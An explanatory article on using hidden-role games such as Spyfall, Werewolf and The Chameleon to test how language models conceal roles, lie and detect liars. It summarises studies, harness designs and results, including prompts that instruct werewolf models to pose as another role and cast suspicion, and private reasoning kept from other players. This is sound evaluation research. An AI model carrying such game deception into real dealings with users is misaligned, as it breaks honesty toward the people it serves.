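# How Hidden-Role Games Such as Spyfall and Werewolf Test Concealment and Deception Detection in AI Agents

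## What hidden-role games are and how a language model plays one

A hidden-role game, also called a social-deduction game, is a party game in which some players secretly have a different role from the rest. Everyone talks and votes as the group tries to work out who they are. The hidden players (the spy in Spyfall, the werewolves in Werewolf) win by escaping identification, and the others win by identifying them. Researchers have language models play these games because winning depends on keeping a secret under questioning and deciding whom to disbelieve, and because a computer can check afterwards who was right.

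### Spyfall

Alexander Ushan designed Spyfall, and Hobby World published it in 2014. Three to eight players each take a card. One card reads "Spy", and the others all show the same place, one of 30 in the game, such as a casino or a pirate ship. According to Hobby World's *Spyfall* page, players question each other about the place for up to eight minutes. Any player may accuse another, and if all the others agree, the accused player reveals their card. The non-spies score if they have caught the spy. The spy can also stop the round to guess the place, and scores alone if the guess is right.

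Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dmitri play a round in which Dmitri is the spy and the other three have cards showing a submarine. Ana asks Ben how he slept. He answers, "Badly. The man in the next bunk snores." His answer fits a submarine, but it would also fit a train or a polar station. Ben then asks Dmitri, "Do you get many visitors?" Dmitri answers vaguely, "Depends on the season." Carla frowns, because nobody visits a submarine in any season. She asks him, "What happens if you open a window?" Dmitri laughs and says he would rather not find out.

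Carla now has good reason to suspect Dmitri, but her question has also helped him narrow down the location. There are few possibilities besides a submarine or a space station for a place with bunks and windows that nobody should open. Leakage is when an ordinary player gives away the secret that the spy is trying to learn. The central trade-off in the game is between leaking and being too vague to look innocent.

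### Werewolf

Werewolf is older than Spyfall. Dmitry Davidoff, then a psychology student at Moscow State University, created it in 1986 under the name Mafia, and Andrew Plotkin added the werewolf theme in 1997. The two names still refer to the same game.

In Werewolf, a moderator secretly deals the roles. Most players are villagers, a few are werewolves, and the werewolves learn who their partners are. Each night the werewolves agree on a victim, who leaves the game. The next day the survivors argue and vote one player out. The villagers win if they vote out every werewolf. The werewolves win once they are as numerous as everyone else, since the village can no longer outvote them. Most versions add special roles on the village side. The most important is the seer, who learns one player's true role each night. A doctor or guard, who can protect someone from the werewolves, is also common.

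Seven players are in a game of Werewolf, and two of them are werewolves. In the morning the moderator announces that Omar is dead. Felix, a werewolf, speaks first and says, "Ines hardly said a word yesterday." Ines protests that she was quiet because she knew nothing. Greta, the seer, takes a risk by saying, "I checked Felix last night. He's a werewolf." Felix calmly replies that he is the seer and that he checked her.

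Two players now claim to be the seer, and the villagers can't look at the cards to check. They can only judge which claim fits better with what each player said and did before. Hugo, the second werewolf, can back Felix, or he can vote against him to look like a loyal villager the next day.

### Who is in the dark

In Spyfall, the hidden player lacks a fact that everyone else knows. In Werewolf, the hidden players know who their fellow werewolves are, while the villagers start out knowing only their own roles.

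| Role | Knows at the start | Wins when |
|---|---|---|
| Spyfall: spy (hidden) | That everyone else is a non-spy, but not the place | The spy names the place, or the others fail to catch the spy |
| Spyfall: non-spy (ordinary) | The place, but not who the spy is | The group catches the spy, or the spy guesses wrong |
| Werewolf: werewolf (hidden) | Who the other werewolves are | Werewolves equal the remaining players in number |
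| Werewolf: villager (ordinary) | Only their own role | The last werewolf leaves the game |
| Werewolf: seer (ordinary) | Only their own role, then one more player's each night | The last werewolf leaves the game |

So the spy has to pretend to know something, while a werewolf has to pretend not to.

The werewolves' knowledge gives them a large advantage, which *Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008) calculates for idealised players. The game has *R* players, of whom *M* belong to the mafia, and its simplest form has no seer. In that form, the citizens' best strategy is a lottery in which everyone announces a random number at the same moment, the sum determines a player, and all the citizens vote against that player. They cannot do better, because the mafia can pretend to be citizens and follow any cleverer strategy until it has a majority. Under the lottery, the two sides have comparable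 chances when *M* is of the order of √*R*, or roughly a hundred mafia members in a town of 10,000. If the game includes a single detective (the seer under another name), the mafia needs a fixed fraction of the town to have comparable chances.

That result slightly complicates using the game as a test. If everyone plays perfectly and there is no seer, the villagers learn nothing from discussion. Whatever a Werewolf match measures must therefore come from the werewolves' imperfect imitation of villagers, or from the information that special roles provide. Nobody plays perfectly, so the game can still serve as a test.

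### The three abilities

Blending in means acting so that others cannot infer one's role or knowledge. This form of concealment does not require lying. Felix lied outright, but Dmitri was vague and said nothing false. Even very crude imitation can work. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a game of The Chameleon, in which every player gives a short clue to a secret word that one player, the Chameleon, does not know. The model playing the Chameleon had been trained on Werewolf but not on this game. It repeated another player's clue and then that player's accusation, and it won.

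The spy's main task is to infer what others know, because the spy has to work out the location from the answers of players who know it. Werewolves also make this kind of inference when they look for the seer, and a careful non-spy does so before every question by estimating how much the spy has already worked out.

Noticing a player who does not fit means spotting someone whose words or votes don't match what an ordinary player would know. Carla did this when Dmitri mentioned the season. This skill is central to detection, but a player who seems odd may be innocent. In that game of The Chameleon, the clues included "wool", "fiber" and "soft", and then Laura offered "south". All five players voted for her, but she was innocent and had just given a strange clue. In some other games, players get one of two similar secret words, and the odd player does not know that they are the odd one, so there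 is no guilty behaviour to notice.

A single role can require both concealment and detection. In Spyfall, a non-spy hides the location from the spy while trying to identify the spy. In Werewolf, the seer looks for werewolves but has to conceal this role at first, because a seer who speaks too early usually dies that night. This mix is part of why the games appeal to testers. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of a public Werewolf benchmark, emphasizes that models play both the truth-seeker and the deceiver.

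### Language models as players

Tests with language models began in 2023. In *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a text game based on Mafia and Among Us, in which one killer shares a locked house with several innocents. Discussion helped the innocents on balance. Groups of GPT-3.5 players banished the killer in 43 of 100 games with discussion and 32 of 100 without. But when the older GPT-3 Curie ran the players, those who had witnessed the murder voted correctly less often with discussion (70%) than without it (82%). In *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 play all seven seats of a Werewolf game. A month later, in *AvalonBench*, Light, Cai and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT, playing the good side in Avalon, won 22.2% of its games against simple rule-based bots, while another rule-based bot in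 the same seats won 38.2%. These results come from older models and don't show how well current ones play.

Researchers now use Avalon, Secret Hitler, Among Us and Blood on the Clocktower in the same way. *Lies We Can See* (2026) moves Among Us into a 3D world where players can deceive through their actions as well as their words.

### One turn, step by step

A language model carries no memory from one call to the next, so the harness, the software that runs the game, has to send it everything again on each turn. The Werewolf harness described in *Game Arena* (2026) shows roughly what would happen if a model played Felix, the werewolf from the earlier example.

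The model first receives a private prompt containing the rules, its role and its goal, which is victory for its team and not personal survival. A villager, for example, may do best by exposing a werewolf and dying for it. A werewolf also needs the names of its partners. The prompts in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) supply these names and, before a speech, instruct the werewolf to choose a role to pose as and a player to cast suspicion on. In such a set-up, the harness tells the model to deceive, and the model only has to carry out the deception.

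The part of the prompt that assigns the role can be very short. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf in Chinese, gave six models, including Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same saved game, round and seat, and changed only one short passage. In one version the model was an ordinary villager, in another it was a wolf that wished to speak as a villager, and in the third it was simply a wolf. Any systematic difference between the speeches must come from that passage.

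After the role prompt, the model receives the public log, which records who is alive, how everyone voted and what everyone said. The harness adds any information that only this role may see, such as a seer's findings, and the model's own reasoning from earlier turns. In long games, all this text may not fit in the prompt. In 2023 Xu and colleagues could fit only the 15 latest messages, a few older ones that a set of rules had selected as informative, and the model's own summary. Light and colleagues had the model summarise its previous summary after each round. Models today can read far more text at once, but the *Game Arena* harness still cuts the history when it is too long, so a player that seems to have forgotten an accusation may not have been shown it.

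The prompt ends with the task, such as an instruction to write a message to the group. The model replies with two labelled fields, one for its private reasoning and one for its public message. Felix's reasoning might be "Greta has checked me. A plain denial loses, so I should claim to be the seer myself," and his message "Greta is lying. I'm the seer." The harness copies only the message into the other players' logs and keeps the reasoning for the researchers. When everyone has spoken, the harness sends each model a new prompt asking for a vote, counts the votes, removes the player with the most votes, and checks whether either side has won. If neither has, the game returns to the night phase and the loop repeats.

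Spyfall needs more changes, since a real-time game would put slow models at a disadvantage. *Multicultural Spyfall* (Wibowo, Elsetohy et al., 2026) replaces the clock with a limit on turns. In its five-player version, each model first questions the next one around the table. Up to five free turns follow, each with a question and answer, a chance for the spy to name the secret, and a vote. A majority is enough to convict, whereas the original rules require a unanimous vote. If the turns run out, the spy wins.

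The loop can also break for reasons unrelated to deception, because models sometimes produce replies that the harness can't read as a move. *Game Arena* reads replies leniently and tries again. Wibowo and colleagues instead make the offending side forfeit, reasoning that a model that cannot follow a format is a weak model. About 19% of their 9,000 games ended with one side quitting, and Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest-rated of the six models, accounted for about 70% of those exits. Forfeiting is a defensible rule for ranking general ability, but if the aim is to measure how well a model hides a role, it makes the score also depend on how well the model follows a format.

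### Why the program always knows the true roles

The program deals the roles and stores them. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) formalizes this. Each game has a hidden assignment *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*_N), with one entry for each of the *N* players. At step *t* there is a public state *s*_t, and each player *i* has a private observation *o*_{i,t}. The harness builds player *i*'s prompt from that observation, the public history and the rules. The full list *z* stays inside the program, and each player sees only the entries its role permits. A werewolf sees the entries for all the werewolves, and the seer sees one new player's entry each night.

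The roles dealt in each game then serve as the answer key for scoring votes. A vote against player 3 is correct if *z*₃ is "werewolf" and wrong otherwise, so no human judge has to establish who was lying. In *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024), even the moderator is an ordinary rule-based program.

The key covers only roles, though, so the program can check only some of what players say. It can mark Felix's "I'm the seer" as false because it gave that card to Greta, but it can't check "Ines seems nervous to me". When a villager accuses an innocent player of being a werewolf, the program can record that the accusation was wrong, but the villager may have believed it.

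## Choosing between a fixed question set and a game

A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions with fixed answers. It costs far less to run than a game and is much easier to repeat, so a game is worth running only if it makes a model do something that a static benchmark does not.

### The same moment as a question and as a turn

In the quarrel between Felix and Greta, each claims to be the seer and calls the other a werewolf. A static benchmark would give the model the rules, a transcript of that morning, and the question "Which of these speakers is lying?" The model would answer once, score a point if it named Felix, and move on to an unrelated question.

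Now suppose the model plays Jonas, a villager in the same game. Nobody has asked him a question, so he has to decide what to find out and from whom. He asks Greta, "Why did you check Felix, of all people?" The question is sensible, but the whole table hears it. Felix learns that Jonas is undecided, and he can prepare a reason for having checked Greta before anyone asks him for one. Hugo, the other werewolf, says Jonas has a point and Greta's choice does seem odd.

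Jonas now trusts Greta less than he did before he spoke. If he votes against her and the others follow, he loses the whole game rather than a single point. Six players were alive that morning, two of them werewolves. Greta is a villager, so voting her out leaves three villagers and two werewolves. The werewolves kill another villager in the night, which leaves two against two, and they win.

### What playing adds

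Language models handle this kind of carry-over badly, at least outside games. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on six tasks, giving the instructions either in one message or spread over several. Performance fell by 39% on average when the instructions were spread out. The models guessed at missing details early, relied on those guesses and did not recover when they were wrong. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), deleting the model's own earlier replies recovered part of the performance lost on maths problems. A Werewolf player can't take back its earlier speeches in this way, because the other players have heard them and can quote them. The 39% figure does not predict how much performance would fall in a game, because the models are from 2025 or earlier and nobody in those conversations was trying to mislead them.

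*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play 22 games, including The Chameleon, a hidden-role game in which players give clues to a secret word. The clue stage is close to a static question, with one prompt and one short reply. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the word away at that stage, but in the discussion that followed, they named it in 70% and 96% of their games, respectively. They leaked it while justifying their suspicions. In one game, GPT-5-mini players hinted at rugby with "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and then one of them explained that all four clues pointed to rugby. A test that ended at the clue stage would have missed all these leaks. The prompt did not warn the players that the Chameleon could read the discussion, so adding that warning might prevent some of them.

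He and colleagues also replayed the same Werewolf deals without discussion. Villagers played by GPT-5-mini won 96% of games with discussion and 30% without it. To check whether the models had merely lost a chance to think before voting, the researchers ran a third version in which each model wrote private reasoning instead of speaking. The villagers won 22% of those games, so they needed what the other players said. A question based on a transcript can include other people's words, but it can't test whether a model gets anyone to say something useful.

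Someone who only wants to know which of the ten models plays best could save a lot of money by using a fixed question set. The models' ratings in the hidden-role games had a rank correlation (where 1 means the same order) of 0.81 with MMLU-Pro, a static test of knowledge and reasoning, and 0.90 with ToMBench, which has questions about what characters in a story know and believe. But the models ranged from one with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5-mini, and over such a range almost any test will rank large models above small ones.

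The two kinds of test can rank models differently when the models are closer in ability. *GPTNT* (2026) tested models on *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, a cooperative game in which one player describes a bomb and another reads out the manual for defusing it. Gemini was the strongest on single-step questions about the game, but this advantage did not consistently carry over into play. InternVL was far behind on questions about the manual but played about as well as Qwen. Players in this game have no reason to lie, so the results show that interaction can change how models rank, but not what further effect deception has.

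### Leaked answers

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers are in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which launched Game Arena in August 2025, cites contamination as a reason for using games. Wibowo and colleagues make the same case for Spyfall. The list of 30 places can be public because each game produces a new conversation that can't be looked up beforehand.

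A model can't memorise the answers to a game, but it can still memorise a way of playing. In the chess matches of *Game Arena*, the models all favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, so the organisers added a version in which every game starts from one of 20 common openings. The ranking hardly changed, so memorised openings had not decided it. Nobody has shown the same for Werewolf, where models could have memorised the extensive advice human players have written about when a seer should speak up.

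Results from games are harder to compare from one year to the next than results from a fixed question set. With a fixed set, a tester can give a new model the same questions an old one answered and compare the two scores directly. A game rating also depends on the opponents and the rules. When the *Game Arena* organisers adjusted their Werewolf rules, the villagers' share of wins fell from 73.4% to 56.7%, although the same model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, filled every seat both times. Companies also withdraw old models, so new ones can't play against them. The report on Game Arena lists this as an unsolved problem.

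A fixed opponent can help a little, because future models could face the same one. He et al. added a scripted player that makes random legal moves. In the hidden-role games, the median model rated 205 points above it, which corresponds to winning about 76% of the time. But the script's strength depends on how it picks among legal moves, and beating a player that accuses people at random takes little skill.

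### Ceilings

Static benchmarks also wear out. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling, and to each other, that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 static benchmarks by comparing the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅, with the uncertainty of that gap, SE:

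*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE, and *S* = exp(−*R*²).

An *S* near 1 means the top five scores are too close to tell apart. When calculating uncertainty, the researchers treat a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n* questions, so that a few very large tests don't dominate. On a test of 10,000 questions, scores of 90% for first place and 88% for fifth give an *S* of about 0.82. If fifth place scored 80% instead, *S* would be about 0.02.

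By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an *S* of at least 0.7. That count depends heavily on the √*n* discount. Without it, scores of 90% and 88% on 10,000 questions would be clearly different. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is more reliable, since it changed little when the researchers varied the discount. Larger tests were less saturated. Private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, although only four of the 60 were private.

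A game avoids a fixed ceiling because the opponents improve too, but its scores are relative. If every model became equally better at lying and at catching liars, the ratings might not change. Wibowo and colleagues point out that a language that makes every model play worse by a similar amount also leaves the rating gaps almost unchanged.

A game may fail to separate the best models even though its scores have no ceiling. After 31,472 games of Werewolf in *Game Arena*, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 had Elo-style ratings of 124 and 122, with almost the same margins of error.

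Scores can also depend on which opponents a model faces. In the Spyfall tournament, Qwen3 30B had a higher rating than Gemma 3 12B but won less than 47% of their games against each other. The choice of opponents may matter less than this result suggests. When He et al. recalculated each model's rating against only the strongest, middling or weakest opponents, it moved by 8 points on average, which changes the expected win rate in an even match by about one percentage point. But they pooled 18 games for that check, and only six had hidden roles. In a test with only two or three opponents, a bad match-up could still distort a model's score.

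### A clear winner

The third attraction is that the program knows who won, so neither a person nor a second model has to grade the play.

Still, an accurate win rate can be misleading about how well an agent played. In Insider, one of the games in *SocialGym*, the group asks yes-or-no questions to find a secret word. One player, the insider, already knows the word and must help without standing out. Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest of the ten models overall, ranked first in this game. Its questions were so poor that only 16% got a yes, so the insider usually had to name the word alone and became the obvious suspect. Qwen3-1.7B's side caught the insider in 76% of the games where someone found the word. GPT-5-mini's players found the word together, which made the insider harder to identify, and they caught the insider in only 26%. In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) make the related objection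 that win rates don't show how an agent failed or whether what it said matched what it had seen and done.

Games are also noisy. If two models are evenly matched, the margin of error on a win rate after *n* independent games is roughly 1/√*n*. A hundred games give a margin of ten percentage points, and a margin of two points takes about 2,500. Too few games can also produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Random samples of 1,000 games from the Werewolf data in *Game Arena* contained about two cycles on average, while samples as large as the full set contained almost none. Telling apart models that differ a lot takes far fewer games. In *SocialGym*, a random fifth of the tournament gave nearly the same overall ranking as the whole.

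Games cost more to run than static questions. The *SocialGym* tournament took 155,971 model calls for 4,588 games, or about 34 calls per result, while a static question needs one. Much of the spending in a typical tournament goes to matches with predictable outcomes. *Game Arena* gives every pair of models a fixed number of games but suggests moving games from lopsided pairs to close ones, which a tester on a small budget should do from the start.

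### Fixed questions from human games

A test can keep the realism of a game and still give every model the same questions. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Survival*, built a static test from *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf series. They took more than 80 games with 48 human players and marked decisive moments involving the winning side's most valuable player. For each moment, the model gets the public record up to that point and chooses which of nine options that player should take.

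The correct option paraphrases what the human did. Some wrong options are the best move for an altered situation, such as one where a clue is hidden or someone's role is swapped. The rest imitate a plausible error, such as trusting a player because he has been friendly. The questions cover five skills, including inferring roles, reasoning about deception and choosing a persuasive statement. In two further tasks, the model chooses whom to vote for and identifies which players are on the other side. The researchers compare its vote with the human's vote, and its answer about sides with the true roles.

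| Model | Nine-option questions (average) | Deception questions | Same vote as the human | Finding the opposing side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.720 | 0.695 | 0.733 | 0.561 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.614 | 0.539 | 0.642 | 0.434 |
| GPT-5 | 0.603 | 0.525 | 0.618 | 0.616 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.602 | 0.502 | 0.782 | 0.580 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.488 | 0.431 | 0.552 | 0.575 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.317 | 0.233 | 0.364 | 0.496 |

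The table shows six of the 15 models tested in 2025. Eight of the 15 averaged below 0.5 on the nine-option questions. The weakest model, GPT-5-nano, scored 0.317, well above the roughly 0.11 expected from random guessing, though Song and colleagues describe its score as close to random.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's wide lead in the first column may be inflated, because the researchers also used it to generate the questions and options, though people checked the results. A model may find it easier to spot the odd one out among options it wrote itself. In the last column, which uses the true roles as its key, GPT-5 is first and Gemini 2.5 Pro is behind GPT-5-mini. The human's move also may not have been the only good one. In one sample item, the right answer is for a werewolf to hint that a partner should reveal himself and end the day. That plan was clever and suited the rules of that variant, but an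 expert might have defended another option. Future models may also have read the transcripts, since the episodes are on YouTube and Bilibili.

A fixed question set lets the tester change one thing and keep the rest of the game the same, whereas a live game would take a different course after the first altered speech. Song and colleagues rewrote all the players' speeches as neutral summaries and asked the same questions again. Scores on the voting and role tasks rose by nearly 7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the original rhetoric had been misleading them. Scores on the nine-option questions fell for both models. The fixed format is limited, however, because the model never asks a question, no werewolf reacts to it, and its earlier answers don't carry over to the next item.

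### What a model believes when it acts

Another way to combine the two approaches is to question the model while it plays. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, August 2026) does this with a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. Each side's king starts as its royal piece, but from the fourth turn a player can secretly transfer that status to another piece, and can do so again later. On every turn, the model chooses a move and gives probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece is, and the program logs the actual location.

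Joshi first checked whether a quick test on isolated positions would predict how a model performs in a game, and found that it did not. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable reply, meaning one with a valid move and a valid set of probabilities, to 89.3% of isolated positions but only 60.9% of the time during games. For a second model configuration, the figures were 53.6% and 12.4%. The isolated test therefore overstated how reliably the models could produce a usable reply. Replies counted even if their probabilities were poor, so these percentages don't directly measure how often the models were right. Some of the decline was also unrelated to secrets. In ordinary chess with the same prompts, Gemini's usable replies also became rarer as the game went on, though less steeply.

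Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had said were more likely than not to be the royal one, and it was right once. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 such captures and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8, though these samples are small. The scores alone would not have shown how accurate these beliefs were. In one game, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave two squares a 70% and a 20% chance of holding the royal piece, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won because that piece happened to be the royal one.

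Being right once in 62 is less bad than it sounds, because players mostly capture exposed pieces, and those are seldom the royal one. No method that Joshi tried, not even a tracker with access to the game's internal state, reliably beat assigning equal probability to every remaining piece. The model's mistake was being confident with little evidence. This may be a general trait of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which another benchmark had ranked the worst of 15 models at stating its confidence. Joshi replies that almost all of the excess error came from the high-confidence captures, whereas a generally overconfident model would do badly everywhere. That reply is unconvincing because a model that gives low probabilities stays close to the equal-probability guess, so the excess error has to come mostly from the cases where it was confident.

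The chess results are a poor guide to games played through conversation. Joshi's game involves no speech, and the opponent is a fixed program that does not react to what the model believes. The opponent's secret can also change during play, while a werewolf stays a werewolf. Werewolf also gives players real evidence for working out the hidden roles, since GPT-5-mini's villagers in *SocialGym* cast 77% of their day votes for a werewolf, against 43% for random voting. Joshi did not test whether performance in the chess variant predicts anything outside it.

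The method used in a fixed question set carries over to a game much better than the scores do. In a hidden-role game, the method is belief elicitation, which means privately asking a model during play how likely each player is to hold each role. The answers can reveal that a correct vote was lucky, which the result alone would not show. The questions have to be asked inside the running game, because a model that answers well about a single saved position may not do so on the third day of a long argument.

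### Which test for which question

A static benchmark is suited to screening many models cheaply, comparing this year's models with last year's, or examining one skill by itself, such as finding the speaker who contradicts the record. It is also the best choice for testing whether a single change, such as different wording, alters a model's judgement. Questions about what other people know are a better proxy for secret-keeping than general tests are. In *SocialGym*, secret-keeping in Spyfall had a rank correlation of 0.91 with FANToM, a test of this kind, and between 0.34 and 0.51 with general tests.

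Spyfall is a good choice for studying how models protect or extract a piece of information. It tests whether a model can prove that it knows something without giving it away, and whether it can work out a fact from other players' guarded answers. It is a weaker test of outright lying, since a spy can often give vague replies instead.

Werewolf is the better choice for testing whether an agent can sustain a lie. A werewolf must keep up a false role through several days of speeches and votes, often alongside a partner whose mistakes can expose them both, and the villagers have time to compare what everyone said. The game also tests whether a seer can persuade a group to act on evidence that only the seer has seen. Because results depend so much on teammates and special roles, testers need to run many games. A tester who can run only 50 would learn more from fixed questions about saved Werewolf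 positions.

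## Testing blending in and inference with Spyfall

In Spyfall, everyone hears every answer, so non-spies can't prove they know the location without also telling the spy something about it. Unlike a werewolf, the spy has to sound informed while using those answers to work out the location.

Readers of older studies may need to check which game each one used, because *GameEval* (2023) gives the name "SpyFall" to a game with two similar secret words, such as "lion" and "tiger".

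### What a clear answer costs

A fifth player now joins Ana, Ben, Carla and Dmitri. Carla knows the place is a submarine, and she gives each of the other four a 25% chance of being the spy. We assume a non-spy's answer fits the true place 95% of the time, while a spy who knows nothing gives an answer that fits only by chance.

Ben's remark about the man snoring in the next bunk fits about six of the 30 places: the submarine, the passenger train, the polar station, the space station, the military base and the pirate ship. A spy who believes the remark can cross off the other 24. Information theory measures this progress in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. Going from 30 places to 6 gives the spy log₂(30/6) ≈ 2.3 bits, out of the 4.9 needed to identify one place.

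Carla considers how likely a spy would be to say the same thing. A blind spy would hit one of six places out of 30 one time in five, so by Bayes' rule her suspicion of Ben becomes

(0.25 × 0.20) / (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.95) ≈ 0.07.

Ben has nearly cleared himself, and Carla's suspicion of each of the other three players rises to 31%. If he had said "It depends on the day", which might fit 24 places, he would have revealed almost nothing to the spy, but also almost nothing to Carla.

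| | Answer fitting 6 places | Answer fitting 24 places |
|---|---|---|
| What the spy learns | 2.3 bits | 0.3 bits |
| Chance that a blind spy's answer fits | 20% | 80% |
| Suspicion of the speaker if the answer fits | 7% | 22% |
| Suspicion of the speaker if it doesn't fit | 84% | 57% |

If the spy allows for the 5% of answers that don't fit, the gains shrink to about 1.9 and 0.1 bits.

Specific answers can quickly reveal the location to the spy. In a five-player game, the spy hears answers from four non-spies. If the answers are independent and each fits six places, two answers leave the spy with less than one wrong place to consider on average. If each answer fits 24 places, all four leave about 11 wrong places, but then the group has almost no grounds for a vote.

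The assumption that the spy knows nothing about the location holds only for the first answer. A spy who has just heard about the bunks can say something that fits all six remaining places, such as "I never get any privacy", and will be right about as often as a non-spy. Carla's suspicion of that speaker should then stay at 25%. Repeating what the players already know is safe for a non-spy, but a spy can do it too, so a non-spy has to add something new to show that they know the location. Speaking early is also harder for a spy than speaking late, so a fair test has to shuffle the seats.

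*Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) proves a version of this trade-off for The Chameleon. In the paper's version of the game, each of *N* players says one word about a secret drawn from a list, then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. A chameleon who is caught can still win by guessing the secret. The proof assumes that the other players agree on a strategy beforehand and that the chameleon knows it. If the other players' words hardly depend on the secret, their chance of winning is not much above 1/*N*, because they can't tell who the chameleon is. If their words differ clearly from one secret to another, their chance shrinks exponentially as players are added, because the chameleon works out the secret.

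A strategy in between does better. Each player names a set of words that contains the secret, and each set is smaller than the last by the same number of words. The first player to name a set without the secret must be the chameleon, and the others then stop giving information. When *K* = *l*(*N* + 1), the group wins with a probability of at least

((ln(*N* + 1) + 0.4) / *N*) × ((*l* − 1) / *l*).

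With four players and 15 words, that code guarantees the group a win rate of about 33%. A group that says nothing informative and votes for a fixed player wins 23% of games. That 23% is a fair minimum to expect from language models, but 33% is not a target because real players have no such code.

### Models say too much

The models that Karabag and colleagues tested did not reach that minimum. They ran 100 games for each pairing, with four players and 16 words. Three copies of GPT-5 found a GPT-5 chameleon in 64% of games but won none, because the chameleon guessed the secret every time. The non-chameleons' highest win rate was 11%, when Qwen3 32B played against itself. When GPT-4.1 played, the chameleon could name the secret from the first non-chameleon's word alone about 85% of the time.

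Telling the models to be cryptic did not solve the problem. Llama 3.1 70B hid the secret better (a caught chameleon guessed it 68% of the time instead of 86%), but the group caught the chameleon half as often, and the group's win rate only went from 6% to 7%. The researchers then added a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards concealment. Caught chameleons now guessed the secret 48% of the time and the group's win rate rose to 11%, but the group still caught few chameleons. Llama lost less often by revealing the secret, but this was mostly offset by losses from failing to catch the chameleon. Qwen3 32B improved more with the same method, raising its win rate from 11% to 18% without catching fewer chameleons.

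Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SNEAK*, reduced the problem to a single message. A model sees a category, up to 12 words and the secret one, and writes a hint of at most five words. An "ally" who knows the secret must pick the hint out from among decoys, and an outsider who doesn't know it must guess the word. Three older language models play both parts. With utility and leakage each scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score for a hint is

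utility × (1 − leakage).

A good hint for "hat" is "rabbit", because it makes the ally think of a magician but gives the outsider little to go on. GPT-5.4 averaged 21 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22, and Gemma 3 27B, the best of the models, scored 35. Human participants scored 59. A crude baseline that offered a synonym for the category scored 28, more than GPT-5.4 or Opus.

That gap probably overstates the real difference between people and models. The human score takes the best of three people's hints for each item, while each model got one attempt. The prompt also told the models to hint strongly at the secret and to avoid hints that would fit many of the words, which is close to an instruction to give the secret away. Qwen3 235B's score rose from 26 to 34 when it was asked to write a hint and then a second hint based on the first, so it had some ability that the original prompt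 didn't bring out.

Models also give away the location in full games of Spyfall. In the four-player version run by He and colleagues, six of the ten models named it in 19% to 82% of their games as non-spies. In 15 of the 91 games where this happened, the spy had named it first and a non-spy only repeated it. The range is 11% to 78% when counting only games where a non-spy named it first. A program that searches transcripts for the location should therefore also record who said it first.

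### Multicultural Spyfall

Wibowo and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in four languages, using ten lists of 30 secrets. Four lists contained the original places in English, Indonesian, Chinese and Egyptian Arabic, and six contained local places and local foods for Indonesia, China and Egypt. Each model played the spy against four copies of each of the other five, 30 times per list, for a total of 9,000 games.

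Nobody can guess or vote during the opening round of five questions. In each of the five free turns that follow, the spy can guess before the vote, because the researchers mainly wanted to see what the spy could infer.

The ratings below come from a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates strength from who beat whom. Leakage is the percentage of a model's non-spy games in which one of its players explicitly gave away the secret.

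| Model | Rating | Games won | Leakage: English | Indonesian | Chinese | Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1136 | 70.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1107 | 66.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 1016 | 51.9% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1003 | 49.9% | 0% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 967 | 44.3% | 0% | 1.8% | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 771 | 17.7% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 29.6% | 13.6% |

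The five models tested in both Spyfall and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' replies, rank in the same order on each. This is weak support for the test, because most of the models differ so much in strength that they are easy to rank. Only Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 12B are close, and the Spyfall data can't reliably separate them. The gaps are wider in Spyfall, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Gemma 3 12B by 133 points in Spyfall, which corresponds to winning 68% of games between them, and by 62 points on Chatbot Arena, which corresponds to winning 59% of comparisons.

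The researchers ran 598 of the Egyptian food games three times each, and the same side won all three runs in only 62% of those games. Gemini 2.5 Flash finished ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro in two of the three runs. The broad tiers stayed the same in every run, with the Gemini models at the top and Llama at the bottom.

### Reading the leakage figures

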